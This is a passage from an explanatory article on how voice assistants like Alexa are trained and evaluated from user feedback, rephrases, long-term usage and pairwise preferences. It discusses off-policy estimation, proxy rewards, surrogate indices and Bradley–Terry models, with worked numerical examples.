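Here n is the number of logged requests, rᵢ is the reward for request i, and π(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that a policy makes the logged choice aᵢ in situation xᵢ. In one of the paper's examples, the old system sent "show me wildlife photography" to shopping and the new one sent it to the user's photos. Suppose that the logs contain 1,000 such requests:

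| | Photos | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy's probability | 10% | 90% |
| New policy's probability | 90% | 10% |
| Logged requests | 100 | 900 |
| Successes | 80 | 180 |
| Weight on each success | 9 | 1/9 |
| Weighted successes | 720 | 20 |

The estimate for the new policy is 740 / 1,000 = 74%, compared with 26% for the old one, and nobody has had to use the new policy yet. But 100 requests carry nearly all the weight, so five more lucky successes with photos would have raised the estimate by 4.5 points. Training selects the policy with the highest estimate, so it tends to favour policies whose estimates were raised by luck. If the old policy had never chosen photos, the logs would contain no photo results to reweight.

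### Limiting how far a new policy can depart from the old one

For this reason, Kachuee and colleagues limit how much each update can change. They measure replication, the rate at which two policies make the same choice:

Replication = 1 − ½ × Σ |π_new(a) − π_old(a)|

In the photo example, this is 1 − ½ × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.2. If engineers require at least 0.9, the system sends a random share of requests to a model that copies the old policy:

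Share sent to the copy = (0.9 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 87.5%

The new policy handles the other 12.5%, so the overall probability of choosing photos rises from 10% to 20%, not to 90%. If the new behaviour works, the copying model gradually learns it, and later updates can change the behaviour further.

Before each release, engineers also check the estimated reward and replication for each kind of request. A policy that fails these checks goes to a human expert. This lets the system update often without a long A/B test each time.

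The researchers ran an A/B test to evaluate the method, with about 6 million customers and four weekly updates. Reward generally rose relative to the old system, but fell between the third and fourth updates. The off-policy estimates had predicted a drop from 93.88% to 93.75%, which was within the team's tolerance, so the team released the fourth policy anyway. Across the tests, the estimates correlated at 0.89 with the rewards measured in live use, although the absolute values differed. The estimates are therefore more useful for comparing policies than for predicting how satisfied users will be.

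For example, the assistant correctly sent "get some cheeto puffs" to shopping instead of a question-answering skill. But it also sent "what is the best song in the world" to a music skill, when the user would have been better off with an answer.

A single limit for every request is crude, since a mistaken purchase matters more than a mistaken song. *Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Self-Learning in Conversational AI Systems* (Kachuee and Lee, 2022) describes a method that lets engineers set a range for each domain and penalises the policy during training when it goes outside that range. In one configuration, replication had to be 99–100% for shopping but 80–95% for general knowledge, where the policy therefore had to try something different at least 5% of the time. In offline tests of that configuration, the method reduced violations of the limits by 78%, averaged across domains,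 but also lowered the estimated reward from 89.45% to 88.41%.

The live results were better. The new method raised reward by 0.19% over the existing system, while the earlier approach with a copying model produced no significant change. The new method also violated the limits 38% less often. However, the two approaches ran in separate weeks, each against its own control group. The live test also used the same 99% minimum for every domain, so it doesn't show whether setting separate limits for each domain helps users.

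A small group of requests can also stop working without much effect on the average reward. When users report a failure, engineers at Amazon write a rule that overrides the policy for those requests. *Scalable and Safe Remediation of Defective Actions in Self-Learning Conversational Systems* (Ahuja, Kachuee and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that tests every new policy on the reported failures and on examples of the right behaviour. If a policy seems likely to repeat a failure and no rule would catch it, engineers update the rule before release. The researchers also add these examples to the training data, giving the bad choices the lowest possible reward and the good ones the highest.

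The researchers had only about 50 examples, drawn from 10 to 15 reported failures, alongside roughly 90 million ordinary records. Training corrected 70% of the examples that the old policy got wrong, and the average reward in an A/B test barely changed (87.81% before and 87.80% after). The new policy also handled all the held-out examples, but there were fewer than 20, and they came from the same incidents as the training examples.

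### Which component gets the blame?

Off-policy learning becomes harder when several models produce one response. If someone says "remind me in a month" and Alexa sets an alarm, the reply "no, not an alarm" reacts to the combined output of the models that chose the domain, the intent and the date. *Feedback Attribution for Counterfactual Bandit Learning in Multi-Domain Spoken Language Understanding* (Falke and Lehnen, 2021) tested ways to assign such feedback to the individual models. It used two public datasets and simulated the feedback, counting a response as good only if every part was right.

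Their best method first trains a model to predict feedback. It then swaps one part of the interpretation for alternatives, such as "reminder" for "alarm", and checks whether the predicted feedback changes. If it hardly changes, that part gets little of the blame. On one dataset, with feedback on five sampled interpretations of each request, the results were:

| Training method | Requests interpreted entirely correctly |
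|---|---|
| Starting models, before any feedback | 57.9% |
| Blame every model for every failure | 45.7% |
| Divide the blame by swapping parts | 81.8% |
| Ignore negative feedback | 82.5% |
| Divide the blame perfectly | 94.5% |

Blaming every model hurt performance considerably, because it penalised the ones that had been right. Ignoring complaints worked slightly better than dividing the blame, though the two were almost equal on the other dataset. The last row shows how much the assistant could learn from complaints if engineers knew which model had caused each one. The gap between that row and the others would probably be wider with real feedback, since real users are less consistent than simulated ones.

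Falke and Lehnen also found that the more accurate methods worked better when given several interpretations of the same request. Alexa's skill policies provided little such variety. In the A/B test by Kachuee and colleagues, the four policies departed from their first choice in only 0.13% to 0.28% of requests.

### When rewriting distorts the next round of training

Query rewriting can also attach feedback to the wrong request. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) explains how this affects the Markov chain that supplies many of Alexa's rewrites.

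Suppose Alexa often mishears "play team" as "play theme". Users correct it, and the chain learns to rewrite "play theme" as "play Team by Lorde". Users then get the right song and stop correcting Alexa. But if the training data contains only the original request, "play theme" appears to have succeeded without a rewrite, so the chain drops the rewrite at the next retraining. Users start correcting Alexa again, the chain relearns the rewrite, and the cycle repeats.

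Recording the rewrite as an extra step, as if the user had said it, fixes this for good rewrites but causes the opposite error with bad ones. Suppose "play la da dee" works well until another part of the system starts rewriting it as "play lady". Users complain about "lady", and the chain now records a path from "la da dee" to failure. This makes "la da dee" look like a bad request that needs rewriting, when the rewrite caused the problem. Users then have to say something like "play la da dee by Cody Simpson" to get their song.

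The altered graph includes both versions of events and weights them by how well the rewrite has worked. For each rewrite, it has three links:

- from the original request to the rewrite, with weight α
- from the rewrite to whatever came next, with weight β = α^ρ
- from the original request directly to whatever came next, with weight γ = 1 − α × β

This α is a single weight, unrelated to the Beta parameter of the same name. It is the estimated probability that rewriting the request raises its success rate, which the system calculates by comparing occasions when Alexa did and didn't rewrite it. The similarity ρ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how close the rewrite is to the user's next request in spelling and sound. A close match suggests that the user is still trying to correct the same request, so it lowers β when the rewrite's record is in doubt. With invented values, the weights look like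 this:

| | Rewrite that works | Rewrite that fails |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| ρ | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| β | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| γ | 0.15 | 0.98 |

For the rewrite that works, most of the weight goes to the path through it, so the system no longer credits "play theme" with a success that came from "play Team by Lorde". For the rewrite that fails, most of the weight goes to the path that skips it. The system multiplies each link's count by these weights, converts the results into probabilities, and scores possible rewrites as before.

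On a test of which requests needed rewriting, the altered graph raised precision by 0.18 and recall by 0.47, both on a scale from 0 to 1. With repeated retraining on new feedback, the old graph got worse at choosing rewrites, while the new one improved. This is the most direct evidence that the loop was a problem and that the change helped. In an A/B test of nearly six weeks, a version that also condensed longer exchanges into single requests had between 22.7% (German) and 31.2% (French) fewer defects than the old graph.

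The new graph still has trouble with rare requests, which provide too few results to estimate α. It is also slow to drop a popular rewrite that suddenly stops working. Ponnusamy and colleagues say dropping it could take about as many complaints as the rewrite had successes, and they suggest giving recent feedback more weight. For now, they rely on separate checks that update more often.

### Using one model as both reward and measure

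Several of these systems use the same signal to train the assistant and to measure whether the training worked. Alexa's feedback interpreter updates the bandit's distributions and also supplies the defect rates that Liu and colleagues report. A similar model of interaction quality determines α in the altered graph and helped to label its test data, although people checked those labels. Amazon Music used playback both to train its bandit and to evaluate it.

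This is a problem because a bandit will favour any option whose measured reward is too high. Suppose that one rewrite fails 20% of the time and users always complain, while another fails 30% of the time but two thirds of those users give up without complaining. If the interpreter counts only complaints, the measured defect rates will be 20% and 10%, and the bandit will choose the second rewrite even though it fails more often. An A/B test wouldn't reveal the mistake, because random assignment makes the two groups of users comparable but doesn't correct errors in how the company measures their satisfaction.

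*When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case, in a simulation of marketing messages. The reward had a correlation of 0.77 with the real goal across individual users, but it ranked the messages in exactly the opposite order to the goal. A policy that maximised the reward picked the worst message and did 50% worse than choosing at random. The researchers designed the simulation to produce this failure, so it doesn't show how often the failure happens. They suggest ranking the options by reward and by the real goal, and stopping if the two rankings point in opposite directions.

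For an assistant, annotators can provide the second ranking. Their check of Alexa's rewriting suggests that most of the measured improvement was real, but the system could learn to exploit the interpreter's mistakes with each new round of training.

Even 20,000 random turns, the size of that check, are too few to confirm the gain from most updates. If about 10% of turns are defects and annotators judge 10,000 turns from each of two policies, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.8 percentage points. Confirming a gain as small as the 0.19% that Kachuee and Lee report would take several hundred thousand labels. Annotating only the requests on which the old and new policies disagree, which made up less than 1% of traffic in their test, would take far fewer labels.

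Annotators also can't learn everything from a log. When listeners asked Amazon Music for "steel drums", its bandit treated the phrase as an artist's name, and 89% of these requests led to enough listening to count as successes. Moerchen and colleagues still concluded that Amazon should treat such requests as genre requests and look for a matching playlist first. An annotator might well agree, but couldn't tell from the log which of those listeners would have preferred the playlist.

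## Can long-term usage serve as a training signal?

Long-term usage means how often a person uses an assistant, for how many kinds of tasks, and over how long a period. In principle, it could reveal poor responses that nobody complained about, because a user who gets a wrong answer may say nothing but use the assistant less the next month. Companies can use this data to judge how the business is doing, to choose between versions in A/B tests, or to train a model.

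| Use | Example | Published evidence for voice assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the business | Are there more monthly users than last year? | Amazon tracks active users, dialogues per user and "downstream impact" |
| Deciding A/B tests | Do people with the new version come back more? | Amazon considers these measures too slow for most tests |
| Training a model | Reward responses after which people return | Apparently none |

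Other products come closer to training on long-term usage. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest trains its recommendations on later behaviour, such as whether users engage more deeply in the same session or take up a new interest. Retention improved in A/B tests, though rewards based on return visits are still future work. Chatbot developers have also used engagement as a reward, as in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023).

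According to Park and colleagues, Amazon prefers faster measures because business measures such as active users and dialogue counts usually aren't sensitive enough to detect a change without making each experiment too long. Measures of failed or unsatisfying requests react sooner and generally move in the same direction as the business measures. Running an experiment longer doesn't always help, either. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) found that the margin of error for several key measures at Microsoft's search engine Bing didn't shrink as an experiment went on.

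### What one unhelpful response does

*Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (Xiu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), a study at Apple, shows how little a single response affects usage. The paper doesn't name the assistant, which is presumably Siri. The researchers sampled about 14,000 English-speaking smartphone users in the United States from two weeks in August 2021, before that autumn's new products could change people's habits. They picked one request per user, and annotators judged whether the response was helpful. The share of helpful responses is about 80% according to the paper's text, but 92% according to its table of counts.

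The researchers then looked at how soon each user came back. Simply comparing the two groups would be misleading, because people who get unhelpful responses may be occasional users who would have stayed away anyway. The researchers therefore estimated each user's propensity score, e(x), which here is the probability of getting a helpful response. They based it on the device, the request and its topic, speech recognition errors, the time of day, and how many days the user had been active before. They then weighted the users as follows:

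Weight after a helpful response = 1 − e(x)

Weight after an unhelpful response = e(x)

These are called overlap weights. In an invented example with two kinds of user, they work like this:

| | Regular users | Occasional users |
|---|---|---|
| Got a helpful response | 900 | 600 |
| Got an unhelpful response | 100 | 400 |
| Propensity score | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Returned after a helpful response | 70% | 40% |
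| Returned after an unhelpful response | 67% | 37% |
| Weighted number, helpful | 900 × 0.1 = 90 | 600 × 0.4 = 240 |
| Weighted number, unhelpful | 100 × 0.9 = 90 | 400 × 0.6 = 240 |

Without weighting, 58% of users return after a helpful response and 43% after an unhelpful one, a gap of 15 points. Most of that gap exists because occasional users get more of the unhelpful responses. Weighting gives both groups the same mix of users, which reduces the gap to the true 3 points.

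Inverse weighting, which Amazon used to evaluate skill routing, can also balance the groups, but it is sensitive to unusual cases. A user who had a 99% chance of a helpful response but got an unhelpful one would count 100 times, compared with 0.99 times under overlap weights. Xiu and colleagues reached similar conclusions with both methods. They also treated users who hadn't returned by the end of the data as not back yet, rather than gone for good.

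An unhelpful response lowered the chance that a user would return, with the largest drop, 3.2 percentage points, at about 24 hours. The difference was statistically significant from 8 to 65 hours and had faded by about a week. Users were also active on fewer days in the three days after an unhelpful response. Over 14 days, the effect was in the same direction but wasn't always significant.

Xiu and colleagues think the effect fades because people forget the bad experience. They may be right, but the gap would probably shrink even if people didn't forget. The measure is whether someone has come back at least once, so people who return late eventually count the same as those who returned early.

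The 3.2 points are a causal effect only if there are no hidden confounders, which are unmeasured factors that affect both the response and the chance of return. For example, someone with a one-off errand may ask for something unusual and have no reason to come back the next day. The request and the user's past activity capture some of this, but probably not all of it. The researchers left it to future work to test how much a hidden confounder could change the result.

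### Why return is a poor label for a response

Even if Apple's estimate is exactly right, whether a user returns is very weak evidence of whether the last response was helpful. Suppose 1,000 users each make one request, and 920 get a helpful response and 80 an unhelpful one. If 60% of the first group return within a day, the estimate implies that about 57% of the second group do. Of the roughly 403 users who don't return, about 35 had an unhelpful response, or 8.6%, compared with 8% of all users. Labelling the last response to each absent user as bad would therefore be wrong more than nine times out of ten.

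The same arithmetic explains Amazon's complaint that experiments are slow. Suppose an update reduces unhelpful responses from 8% to 7%, again with one request per user. Next-day return would rise by 0.032 percentage points, and an A/B test would need about 37 million users per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If annotators judged the responses instead, about 11,000 users per group would be enough. Real users make many requests, so the effects could add up, but in this example the test based on next-day return needs over 3,000 times as many users.

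### Users who adapt and users who leave

The second part of Apple's study covers every request that 5,000 randomly chosen users of the new software made in the six months after the product releases. The researchers counted people as new if they hadn't used the assistant in the first 60 days but did so later. These people made up 17% of the sample, though some were probably existing users returning after a break.

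To compare how people worded their requests, the researchers used perplexity, which measures how unexpected a sentence is to a language model trained on requests about the same topic. For a request with n words:

Perplexity = P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ)^(−1/n)

A perplexity of 5 means that predicting each word was about as hard for the model as choosing between five equally likely ones. "What is the weather" scored 3.3, while a question about the barometric pressure in a particular place scored 27.1.

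In the first month, new users' requests had 30% higher perplexity than existing users' requests, but the gap gradually closed. Xiu and colleagues suggest that some people learned to ask for what works and others left. Average perplexity was 10.6 for people active for no more than 30 days and 7.5 for those who stayed active for more than three of the four follow-up months. The paper doesn't show how much each explanation contributed.

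Both can make an assistant's logs look better when the assistant hasn't improved. In the August sample, 19.8% of high-perplexity requests got an unhelpful response, compared with 6.7% of the others. Suppose that high-perplexity requests fall from 30% of new users' traffic to 10%:

| | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| High-perplexity requests | 30% | 10% |
| Unhelpful responses to these | 19.8% | 19.8% |
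| Unhelpful responses to other requests | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Unhelpful responses overall | 10.6% | 8.0% |

The overall failure rate falls by a quarter, even though the assistant still fails at each kind of request as often as before. A model that learns from the later logs is also trained on fewer examples of the requests that people gave up on.

Surveys can be biased in a similar way, because unhappy users are less likely to be around to answer. If s is the true share of satisfied users and Δp is how much less likely dissatisfied users are to return, Xiu and colleagues' formula for the error simplifies to:

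Error = s × (1 − s) × Δp / (1 − (1 − s) × Δp)

In their example, 60% of users are satisfied and Δp is 0.3, so a survey of active users gives 68%. But the largest gap they measured was 0.032, at which the survey would give 60.8%, an error that hardly matters. A run of failures might drive away many more people than a single one does, but the study didn't measure that. The researchers recommend sampling from everyone who has used the assistant, including people who have stopped, and looking at new users separately.

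### When more use means worse service

Usage can also rise because a product gets worse. Kohavi and colleagues describe a bug in a Bing experiment that gave users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements when the ordinary results were poor.

To find a better measure, the researchers split the number of queries into three parts:

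Queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

Suppose 1,000 users each have 10 sessions a month with 2 queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries. If a fault raises queries per session to 2.2, the total rises to 22,000. If users then get frustrated and cut back to 9 sessions a month, the total falls to 19,800, but a short experiment may end before that happens. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend increasing sessions per user. Fewer queries per session are good only if users still find what they need.

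Bing later made its results worse on purpose to study the effect. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that users first put more effort into refining their searches, then gradually came back less often.

The "Fearless" session shows the same problem. It took five requests, including two "stops", to play one song, so a count of requests would score it five times as high as a session in which Alexa played the right song immediately. Counting sessions avoids this, but the count can fall when the assistant improves. If Alexa learned to turn on someone's lights every evening without being asked, that person would need fewer sessions and would probably be happier.

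### Predicting long-term use from short-term measures

Companies that can't wait months for a result often use a surrogate, a short-term measure that stands in for a long-term one. A surrogate index combines several such measures into a prediction:

Surrogate index = average long-term outcome among users with the same short-term measures S and characteristics X

Engineers could use an assistant's logs from last year to train a model that takes each person's defects, rephrases and sessions in the first week and predicts how many days they will be active in the sixth month. They could then run a one-week A/B test and compare the predictions for the two groups.

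*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind this method. The experiment must be free of confounding, which random assignment ensures. The new version must affect the long-term outcome only through the short-term measures. Those measures must predict the outcome equally well in the old data and in the experiment.

The last two assumptions are the weakest. People with a lot of free time may use an assistant heavily in both the first week and the sixth month, but increasing first-week use won't necessarily make anyone stay. Sigerson and colleagues, who based their paper on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, give the example of a company that finds a link between engagement at 7 days and at 60 days. A team then sends users a notification every seven days. Engagement at 7 days rises, but it no longer predicts engagement at 60 days. *Nonparametric Jackknife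 Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that in the worst case, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox, short-term engagement rises while retention falls.

Most experts at the workshop thought such reversals were rare. In 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) concludes that running more, shorter tests is probably worth the loss in reliability.

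But one exception is a change in the quality or relevance of content, which is close to what happens when engineers retrain an assistant. Facebook removed some quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Sigerson and colleagues recommend learning surrogates from past long-term experiments where possible, though few companies have run enough of them.

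A surrogate can also serve as a training target. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares rules a company could use to choose which customers to target. A rule trained on predicted 18-month revenue beat the company's existing approach, while one trained directly on revenue from the first six months did not detectably beat it. No published study appears to do the same for a voice assistant.

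### How smart speaker use changes over months

Anyone training an assistant on long-term usage would also have to allow for novelty, since people often play with a new speaker and then settle into a few habits. Anand (2021), in *Alexa, Why Are You Still Here?*, reported from internal Amazon documents that in some years 15% to 25% of new Alexa users had stopped using it by the second week. According to another document, new users found half of the features they would ever use within three hours. In Voicebot's *Alexa Faces Uphill Battle to Hold User Interest* (2021), Amazon replied that the three-hour figure was from 2016 and out of date, and that the vast majority of customers who register a device are still active a month later. That last claim could be true even if 15% of new users stopped in the first week.

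Independent studies are small and disagree about whether use declines over time. *Investigating the Day-to-Day Experiences of Users with Traumatic Brain Injury* (2023) summarises a study in which families used their Echo Dot less over time and often heard about new uses from friends and relatives instead of the Alexa app. *Embracing Companion Technologies* (2020) discusses a 12-week study of eight households that eventually abandoned their Echos, including one person who "simply forgot" about Alexa. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026) followed one user with Down syndrome for nine months and found no decline. That person generally made 600 to 850 requests a month and used Alexa most after getting the device back following an interruption.

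*A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (2022) notes that use seems to stabilise after the playful phase, but that there is little data on longer periods. A stable level is also hard to interpret, because someone who sets a timer every evening may be content with the assistant or may have given up on using it for anything else.

### Downstream impact

Amazon's best-known long-term measure is based on customer spending. Kanebridge News' *Alexa Is in Millions of Households—and Amazon Is Losing Billions*, a reprint of a 2024 Wall Street Journal report, describes "downstream impact" as an estimate of how much people spend with Amazon after they buy a product. A team of economists developed it in 2011. It suits the Kindle, because people who buy an e-reader tend to buy e-books, but Echo owners mostly set alarms and checked the weather, which earned Amazon nothing directly.

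Amazon's devices business lost over $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. Former employees said that the devices team used the top end of the estimates to justify its costs, and that two teams could claim the same revenue. For example, if a customer bought an Echo and a Fire TV stick and then joined Prime, both device teams could claim part of the subscription revenue. Andy Jassy, who became chief executive in 2021, often asked for a path to profit that didn't count downstream impact. Amazon says it will keep judging its businesses partly by how they help other parts of the company grow.

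The statistical difficulty is that people who buy an Echo may already have been heavy shoppers. More, Kotwal and colleagues (2024), in *Double Machine Learning at Scale to Predict Causal Impact of Customer Actions*, describe how Amazon estimates the effect of a customer's action on later spending, without using the term downstream impact. One model predicts each customer's spending from their history, and another predicts whether they will take the action. The researchers then compare what the models failed to predict:

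Actual − predicted spending = β × (actual − predicted action) + error

Here β is the estimated effect of the action. For one anonymised action, the researchers estimated β at 240, with a margin from 224 to 255, after excluding customers who were almost certain to take the action or not to take it, and rescaling the scores. Without these steps, the estimate was 844, with a margin from −244 to 1,932. An estimate this sensitive to the method needs a lot of care, and it still assumes there are no hidden confounders.

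*Valuing an Engagement Surface using a Large Scale Dynamic Causal Model* (Mukerji, Ravi and colleagues, 2024) addresses the double counting. An engagement surface is a feature that helps customers shop, and the paper doesn't say which one it studied. The method credits each product with the spending it adds, averaged over every order in which a customer could have acquired the products. Suppose an Echo alone leads to $40 of extra spending, a Fire TV stick alone to $60, and both together to $80. Counting each product separately would give a total of $100. The Echo adds $40 if the customer gets it first and $20 if they get it second, so the method credits it with $30. The Fire TV stick is credited with $50, which brings the total to the correct $80.

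In their model, the researchers also assume that if someone uses the feature and buys something in the same week, the feature influenced the purchase. This gives the feature too much credit when a customer buys first and then asks where the parcel is, but they expect such cases to be fairly infrequent.

Even a perfect estimate of downstream impact would make a bad training label, because it measures a customer's value to Amazon rather than how well the assistant served them. Training on it would reward the assistant much more for suggesting purchases than for setting timers correctly. Amazon has already had to limit advertisements on its speakers because the ads bothered users.

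### What the Alexa+ figures show

Amazon reports much higher usage for Alexa+, its newer assistant built on large language models. In early 2026, Tom's Guide's *I asked the VP of Alexa+ about Amazon's AI* reported that customers used it two to three times as often as the older Alexa. In March, an Amazon executive told Modern Retail (2026) that use kept growing every week rather than levelling off after the novelty passed, and that customers completed three times as many purchases on their devices. By mid-year, Quartz cited company figures showing more than 2.5 times as many conversations.

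These figures are good evidence that people who have Alexa+ talk to it a lot. They don't show that it completes more of their tasks, because a conversational assistant encourages follow-up questions. If people speak to Alexa+ 2.5 times as often but need twice as many requests for each task, they complete only 25% more tasks. Early users may also have been unusually enthusiastic.

The latest sales figures have similar problems. Retail Dive (2026) reports from Amazon's second-quarter earnings call that over 350 million people had used Alexa for Shopping in the past 12 months, and that its American users spent 40% more per order than other shoppers. People who tried Alexa+ also joined Prime at nearly 25% higher rates. But people planning a large order have more reason to ask for help, and people who like Amazon's services are probably more willing to try both Alexa+ and Prime.

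The 350 million aren't a count of voice assistant users either. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) reports that Alexa for Shopping works in the Amazon app and on the website without an Echo. It also reports that the product replaced Amazon's shopping chatbot Rufus, which had over 300 million users in 2025. To find out whether Alexa+ keeps people coming back, Amazon could offer it to a random half of eligible households and compare the two halves a year later. It doesn't appear to have published such a test.

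## Do these signals show what users prefer?

When a request fails and the user's rephrased request succeeds, an engineer can treat the two responses as a preference label, with the second marked as better than the first. From the "Fearless" session, the engineer could record that Taylor Swift's song is a better response to "play Fearless" than Pink Floyd's.

Amazon has trained on similar data. To teach a model to rank possible rewrites, Fan and colleagues assembled about 20 million sets of a failed request, a good rewrite and a bad one. For "voice room light off", the good rewrite was "boys room light off" and the bad one was "gold room light off". A rewrite counted as good if it had the same interpretation as the user's own rephrase. The bad rewrites came from Amazon's search system, and users never heard the results of those rewrites. The labels therefore record what people asked for next,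 which isn't quite the same as a choice between two responses.

### Learning scores from pairs

The usual way to learn from such pairs is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a score, u, and turns two scores into a probability:

P(A is preferred to B) = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B))

Liang and colleagues used this formula, written differently, to compare socialbot conversations. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. If 60 of 100 records favour Taylor Swift over Pink Floyd, the best-fitting gap is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Fan and colleagues used a simpler, related method that only pushes the good rewrite's score above the bad one's by a set margin.

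The formula treats every record as valid, but a rephrase pair is a valid label only if the user's goal stayed the same, the same person spoke both times, and the follow-up was a judgement on the first response. Any of these conditions can fail in ordinary use. A listener may hear Pink Floyd and decide they want something livelier. A parent may ask for "Fearless" and get the right song, only for a child to shout "stop" and ask for Taylor Swift. Someone may also change the music because guests have arrived, just as a person may edit an assistant's draft for reasons other than correcting a mistake.

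Software also has to find the pairs. Park and colleagues report F1 scores just over 70 out of 100 for both the tool that flagged Alexa's defects and the one that detected rephrases. If precision and recall were equal and the two tools erred independently, only about half of the pairs (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%) would contain both a real defect and a real rephrase. The true share is probably higher, since a real rephrase usually follows a real defect, but many of the 8 million pairs must have been wrong.

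*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses 1,000 exchanges from a public chatbot site in which the user seemed unhappy with the first response. A reward model, which is trained to score responses, compared the first response with the one after the complaint. The second response scored higher 58% of the time when the model was given the user's follow-up, but only 25% of the time when it was given the original request alone.

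So, judging by the reward model, marking the second response as better would have been wrong for the original request in three cases out of four. The follow-up often adds something new, such as a request to label an axis on a chart, and the second response then answers a different question. Some of the failures happened because the older chatbots in these logs often didn't fix the problem, or because the researchers' detector mistook other turns for feedback. On hand-labelled conversations, about 39% of the turns it flagged were not feedback.

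Training on the complaints had mixed results too. The researchers had a stronger model write new responses that took each complaint into account, then trained a small chatbot on those responses. With one set of logs, the chatbot's score on short questions rose from 6.09 to 6.86 out of 10, but its score on a harder benchmark fell from 26.0 to 23.4. Liu, Zhang and Choi suggest that a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. Praise was also an unreliable label, since some users praised a chatbot for complying with a request it should have refused.

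### One default for 100 homes

Even if every pair is sound, combining pairs from different people creates another problem. Suppose that 100 homes ask for "Fearless". Sixty want Taylor Swift, 40 want Pink Floyd, and the assistant plays Pink Floyd for everyone:

| What the assistant plays | Defects | Homes served well before that now get the wrong song |
|---|---|---|
| Pink Floyd for everyone | 60 | – |
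| Taylor Swift for everyone | 40 | 40 |
| The home's usual artist if known (70% of homes), otherwise Taylor Swift | 12 | 12 |
| The right artist for every home | 0 | 0 |

Switching the default to Taylor Swift cuts defects by a third, but 40 homes that used to get the song they wanted no longer do. The change would still look like a clear success in an A/B test.

The Bradley–Terry model can't represent this disagreement. It gives Taylor Swift a 60% chance of being preferred, which could also mean that every home slightly favours her. A system that picks the response with the highest score will play Taylor Swift every time.

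With more than two options, the result can be stranger. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but that the model doesn't see. Here, the hidden context is which home a request comes from. The paper proves that, with hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, people prefer it to the others.

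Add an obscure cover version to the example. Suppose the 60 homes rank Taylor Swift first, Pink Floyd second and the cover last, while the other 40 rank Pink Floyd first, the cover second and Taylor Swift last:

| | Preferred to Taylor Swift | Preferred to Pink Floyd | Preferred to the cover | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor Swift | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Pink Floyd | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
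| The cover | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Pink Floyd gets the highest score, although most homes would rather hear Taylor Swift than either of the others. Pooled training can therefore fail a majority as well as a minority. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists both problems among the failures to expect from chatbots trained this way.

The proof assumes that people compare every pair of options equally often, but in an assistant's logs they don't. While Pink Floyd is the default, the 60 unhappy homes produce 60 pairs in favour of Taylor Swift, and the 40 happy homes produce none because they have nothing to rephrase. A model trained only on these pairs would predict that everyone prefers Taylor Swift. After the default switches to Taylor Swift, the next batch would contain 40 pairs in favour of Pink Floyd and none against. Engineers can avoid this by including requests that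 went well, as Park and colleagues did for most of their training data.

Pairwise comparisons also leave out how much each person cares about the choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and learns from its customers' preferences. Most of the customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This saves the majority a little reading, but a poorer student may miss information they need to afford college. The same problem can arise when an assistant learns which songs to play, though a wrong song does far less harm.

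Their remedy is to learn a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide range shows that people disagree, or that the labels mix different standards. For "Fearless", a wide range could prompt the assistant to ask which song the user meant, but the assistant couldn't learn from it which homes want which song.

### Personalisation and what it costs

The obvious response is to give different users different answers to the same request. Fan and colleagues point out that "play imagine" means John Lennon's song to some people and Ariana Grande's to others, and they intended their personal index for such cases. In the invented example, knowing the usual artist for 70% of homes would reduce defects from 40 to 12.

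This works only if the company keeps a record of what each person or household has asked for. Fan and colleagues found that a longer history, such as 90 days, gave more chances to correct errors than the 30 days they chose because of limits on speed and storage. Their paper doesn't discuss whether users would mind. Personalisation also doesn't help with a new customer's requests or with anyone's first request of a particular kind, so some people will always get the majority's answer.

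### Do choices reveal preferences?

A personalised system can misjudge what a user prefers, even when it has a lot of data about them. Learning from behaviour relies on revealed preference, the idea from economics that if someone chooses one option over another, they prefer it. Paul Samuelson set out this idea in 1938. The alternative is to ask people, which gives stated preferences. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) notes that neither is fully reliable, because people don't always act rationally and their answers depend partly on the wording of the question.

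Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who relies on revealed preference will refill the bowl, though the guest may have been hoping someone would take it away. The host means well, and even a company that wanted only its users' happiness would face the same problem.

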